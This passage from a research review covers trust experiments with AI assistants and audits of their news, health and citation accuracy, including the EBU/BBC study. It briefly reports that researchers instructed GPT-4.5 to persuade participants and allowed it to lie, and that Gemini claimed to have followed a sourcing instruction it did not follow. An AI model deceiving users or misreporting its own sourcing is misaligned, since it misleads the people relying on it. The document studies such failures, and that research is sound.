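Learning the correct answer afterwards helps, as long as it comes promptly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an adviser argued for assigned answers to questions about subjects such as physics and probability. In the third, 420 students got advice on five questions. Some chatted with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, while others saw only a one-line hint. The advice on the first four questions was either all correct or all wrong. The fifth was a question the student had already answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. The table shows how many students who chatted with the model switched to the wrong answer.

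| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted a model about as much when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right (the difference in the second row is not statistically significant). An earlier experiment with 128 students had the same result. Those students were unsure of their answers to the final question, and about 90 per cent of them deferred to the model, whatever its record.

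Feedback let students match their trust to the model's accuracy, but two-thirds of those who had seen it be right four times then abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of when the model disagreed. A good record makes a rare mistake more persuasive, so the errors of very accurate assistants are still worth measuring.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or misleading. Colds clear up by themselves, so a person who takes antibiotics for a cold on an assistant's advice will get better anyway and may credit the advice.

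General warnings seem to help little. The instructions told students who talked to the model that it might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this was not enough. The warning may still have had a small effect, which the experiment couldn't measure because it had no group without the warning.

Warnings attached to particular claims seem more promising. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people compare cars using GPT-3 and coloured some of the figures in its answers. Figures were red if the model gave them a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent with red and green. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed about the same, so the colours made people more suspicious of wrong answers without making them more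 suspicious of correct ones.

The set-up was favourable, however, because the researchers secretly gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. Anyone who saw red highlighting and asked again therefore got good figures. A real assistant might repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence, as systems in NTCIR's task on film questions often did.

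Li and Aral found that colouring lowered trust even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. This drop in trust could be a benefit or a loss, depending on whether the answers deserved trust, which trust ratings don't measure. Explaining how AI search works had no effect on trust on average.

Knowledge also offers some protection against incorrect results. Pogacar and colleagues found that, among students who saw mostly incorrect search results, those who knew the treatment well were right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. The students who knew the treatment well still did no better than students who had seen no results.

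### How far the results carry over

None of the participants in these experiments had much to lose from a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer, and the students judging medical treatments were only pretending to need them. Someone who is ill might check more carefully, or might check less because they desperately want a treatment to work. Sessions were also short. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes, while many people have used the same assistant for years.

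*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, found that about a third simulated an AI system instead of using a working one. Simulation gives researchers control over the errors, but made-up errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. GPT-4.5's errors were unusual in another way, because the researchers had told it to persuade people and allowed it to lie. Conversations with it changed more minds than the one-line hints did (42 against 17 per cent), so an assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake and does not argue for it may mislead fewer people.

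All the named models are now out of date. This most affects the findings on the gap between a model and its users, which should shrink if newer assistants ask better questions, and has less effect on the findings about how people respond to wrong answers. Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are probably harder for an ordinary reader to detect.

### Which campaign measures the experiments support

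The experiments tested properties that the campaigns try to measure, but not the scoring formulas themselves.

| Campaign measure | What the experiments add |
|---|---|
| Relevance (nDCG) | Not enough alone, since decisions varied widely among lists that were all on topic |
| Help and harm in search results | Good support for separating correct from incorrect pages; weaker support for giving top places extra weight |
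| Accuracy of answers | Partial support, since wrong answers mislead people but a more accurate model helps its users less than its score suggests |
| Citation support | Trust does not reliably follow it; its effect on decisions remains untested |
| Stated confidence | Some support for marking doubtful claims; NTCIR's HMR formula remains untested |
| Nuggets, consistency, fair exposure and DRAGUN's reader reports | Untested in these experiments |

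A direct test would show people the output of two systems with different campaign scores and compare their decisions. It would need far more people than the 2017 study by Pogacar and colleagues, which had 240 decisions for each kind of list. Those lists were either 80 or 20 per cent correct, and two good systems differ much less. If one system led to correct decisions 60 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent, researchers would need roughly 1,500 decisions per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

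## Audits of search engines and assistants in public use

Experiments can show how a wrong answer affects someone's decision, but not how often people get wrong answers. Auditors try to measure this by questioning the search engines and assistants that the public uses. In October 2025, a group of public broadcasters reported that 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. Google's Gemini accounts for much of that figure, and the wording of the broadcasters' questions may have exaggerated the problems. Audits catch some faults that evaluation campaigns hardly measure, such as presenting a politician's opinion as fact, but audit scores are harder to reproduce.

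### Testing a product from outside

In a shared evaluation campaign, teams volunteer their systems and submit runs that stay fixed. Auditors, by contrast, type their own questions into a commercial product, as any customer could, and save the replies. They can't see the index or the model, so if an assistant gives an outdated death toll for an earthquake, they can't tell whether it failed to retrieve the latest article or misread it.

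The product can also change without notice. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it in May and June 2025, but it had moved to GPT-5 by the time they published in October. An audit therefore measures a product only as it was when tested, and nobody can rerun it on the same version.

### The EBU and BBC study

The BBC tested four assistants on its own in December 2024, then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

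A total of 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. For each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For example, an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The table shows the percentage of answers with significant issues. The accuracy row leaves out misquotations, and the last row covers only answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own content.

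| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sources back the claims | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Facts are accurate | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Enough context for a non-expert | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion is distinct from fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

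Counting minor issues as well, 81 per cent of answers had some kind of problem.

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45 to about 34 per cent. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. It made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check in 54 per cent of its answers, compared with no more than 4 per cent for any other assistant. An answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

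But Gemini had the lowest share of significant factual errors. Including misquotations, which were most common in Gemini's answers, puts all four assistants between 18 and 22 per cent. Ranking the assistants by sourcing would therefore not reliably show which one gets the facts right, much as support did not reliably indicate harm in BioGen, TREC's medical track.

Many of the errors came from old information. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that the current pope was Francis, and in the same answer that Francis had died on 21 April 2025. The assistants made significant errors, not counting sourcing errors, in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance, so the study probably understates the problems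 with breaking news.

### Have the assistants improved?

EBU (2025) said in its press release that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no full repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published that July, still quotes the October 2025 figures.

The best available comparison is between the BBC's two rounds, about six months apart. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers to 37 per cent of 237. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the questions changed between rounds, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

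### Citation audits since 2023

In an early audit in 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people judge the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These measures closely resemble support recall and support precision in TREC's RAG track.

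In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts. Its researchers gave the chatbots excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among its first three results, which showed that the task was possible and gave the test a baseline that most audits lack. Together, the chatbots got more than 60 per cent of the queries wrong, with error rates from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so these rates are weak evidence of how chatbots perform on ordinary questions.

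*DeepTRACE* (2025) automates much of the work. Its software splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Suppose an assistant correctly writes that antibiotics don't help against colds and cites a page of pharmacy opening hours, but also lists a health service page that supports the statement. Comparing the tables shows that the assistant found a good source but cited the wrong one. If no listed source supported the statement, the fault would be different and more serious.

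The audit covers ordinary AI search and "deep research" modes from products including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Deep research modes spend longer searching and write longer reports. Large fractions of the statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. On debate questions, the systems often gave one-sided answers with great confidence.

The newer audits show that citation problems have persisted, but the rate of these problems can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures. In 2023, about half of sentences lacked full support, while the broadcasters found in 2025 that 31 per cent of answers had significant sourcing issues. Counting faulty answers can give a much higher rate than counting faulty sentences. If each sentence in a ten-sentence answer has a 4 per cent chance of a serious sourcing fault, independently of the others, about a third of the answers will contain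 at least one. The 2023 judges, however, counted any sentence without full support, including ones whose faults the journalists might have called minor.

### Health summaries and propaganda

The EBU and BBC left out Google's AI Overviews because Google often did not show them for current news, but it does show them for many health questions. Desheng Hu and colleagues (2025) audited AI Overviews with 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They compared each one with the featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google may place on the same results page. The two were inconsistent with each other in 33 per cent of cases. Both scored highly on relevance, but only 11 per cent of the AI Overviews and 7 per cent of the snippets contained medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor. Neither researchers nor parents can tell from an inconsistency alone which of the two is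 wrong.

In January 2026 the Guardian published examples of Google's AI Overviews that medical experts considered dangerous. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of the usual recommendation. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. Such an investigation can establish that a serious error happened, which may be enough to get it fixed, but it can't measure how often errors occur because the reporters were looking for failures.

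A more encouraging result came in August 2026, when the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from their format, because a list of links can't correct a false premise in the user's question.

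A month later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported on an audit by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation. The two findings are compatible, because an assistant can reject a false story about a monastery and still cite a sanctioned outlet when asked about something else. A headline that chatbots are "good" or "bad" with propaganda is therefore not much use unless readers know what the chatbots were asked.

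### Where audits and campaigns overlap

| What the EBU and BBC asked | Closest campaign measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sources back the claims? | Support in TREC's RAG and RAGTIME tracks | Journalists rate a whole answer, TREC's assessors rate sentences |
| Are the facts accurate? | Correct answers in TREC's health track | Journalists judge news that may change within days |
| Is there enough context? | Nuggets | Journalists use no fixed list of facts and can penalise a misleading omission |
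| Is opinion distinct from fact? | None among the measures described here | – |

The last two questions reveal faults that a support score can miss. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The claim had a source, an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but the answer presented it as fact.

Missing context can be just as misleading. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source recorded 219 events, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them. The correct proportion was therefore 25 of 29, or 86 per cent, not the 11 per cent implied by ChatGPT's answer. Because both 25 and 219 appear in the source, a careless check of the answer against it would miss the error.

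A citation can support a claim that is long out of date. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way and cited a BBC article from 2006. The journalists could mark this answer down because they judged answers against the facts at the time of the test.

However, campaigns have better controls. The broadcasters' 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions. Most of the broadcasters had covered these questions, which favours big international stories. Each broadcaster asked each assistant each question once, so the study can't distinguish a recurring fault from a one-off error.

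A bigger gap is that the published method doesn't include having two journalists rate the same answer, so there is no equivalent of the κ that researchers calculate for TREC's assessors. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. That range is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. With about 120 answers each, nearly all the broadcasters would fall between about 36 and 54 per cent if their true rates were the same. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter. The EBU and BBC accept that differences in interpretation probably contributed.

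Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant. This would remove false alarms but not find problems the journalist had missed, so it may have made the totals slightly too low. *DeepTRACE* compared its LLM judge with human raters and found agreement. Its automation also makes an audit much easier to repeat when a product changes.

### Replies and objections

The companies said little publicly in reply to the broadcasters. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked them for comment. It also notes that Google had earlier said on Gemini's website that it welcomes feedback, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on the problem of models generating false information. None of these statements addresses the study's method, although there is a reasonable case against it.

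The best objection is that the broadcasters put an instruction before every question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", that ordinary users rarely type. They did this to see how the assistants treated their journalism. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction may have caused Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them. If so, the 72 per cent figure partly reflects how badly Gemini handled an unusual request, and the rate for ordinary questions could be much lower. The behaviour would still be a fault, since Gemini claimed to have followed an instruction that it hadn't followed. Asking half the questions without the instruction would have shown whether it raised the rate.

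The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names protects against favouring one company over another, but not against judging them all too harshly. The errors are harder to excuse because the assistants had better access to good sources than usual. Many broadcasters normally block assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

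Finally, every model in the study is out of date, so the 45 per cent figure does not measure the error rate of assistants in December 2026.

### Could audits inform ChatGPT's risk assessment?

From January 2027, the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the service's designation under the Act to be answered only as the European Commission supervises it, so it is not yet clear what role outside evidence will play.

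Audits like the broadcasters' could help find risks. They cover languages that a company may test less, and their examples show how errors happen. In the EBU and BBC study, for instance, assistants were more likely to give no links when they answered in languages other than English. But a risk assessment also needs to estimate how many people an error reaches and how badly it could hurt them, which outsiders can't do alone. If ChatGPT gave the wrong polling date in 2 per cent of answers and 500,000 people asked, about 10,000 would get the wrong date. Auditors could measure the error rate, but they would need OpenAI's data to know how many people asked.

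A useful audit would sample questions that people in the EU actually ask, and the law's provisions on researchers' access to data could matter most at this step. It would ask each question several times and in several languages, with two people rating at least some of the answers. The auditors should keep some questions secret, because a company could otherwise correct its answers to the published ones and leave similar errors in place. They would need to repeat the audit after major updates, using automatic judges checked against human ratings to keep the cost down. They should score the severity of errors separately, since a wrong polling date or drug dose matters far more than a wrong World Cup venue.
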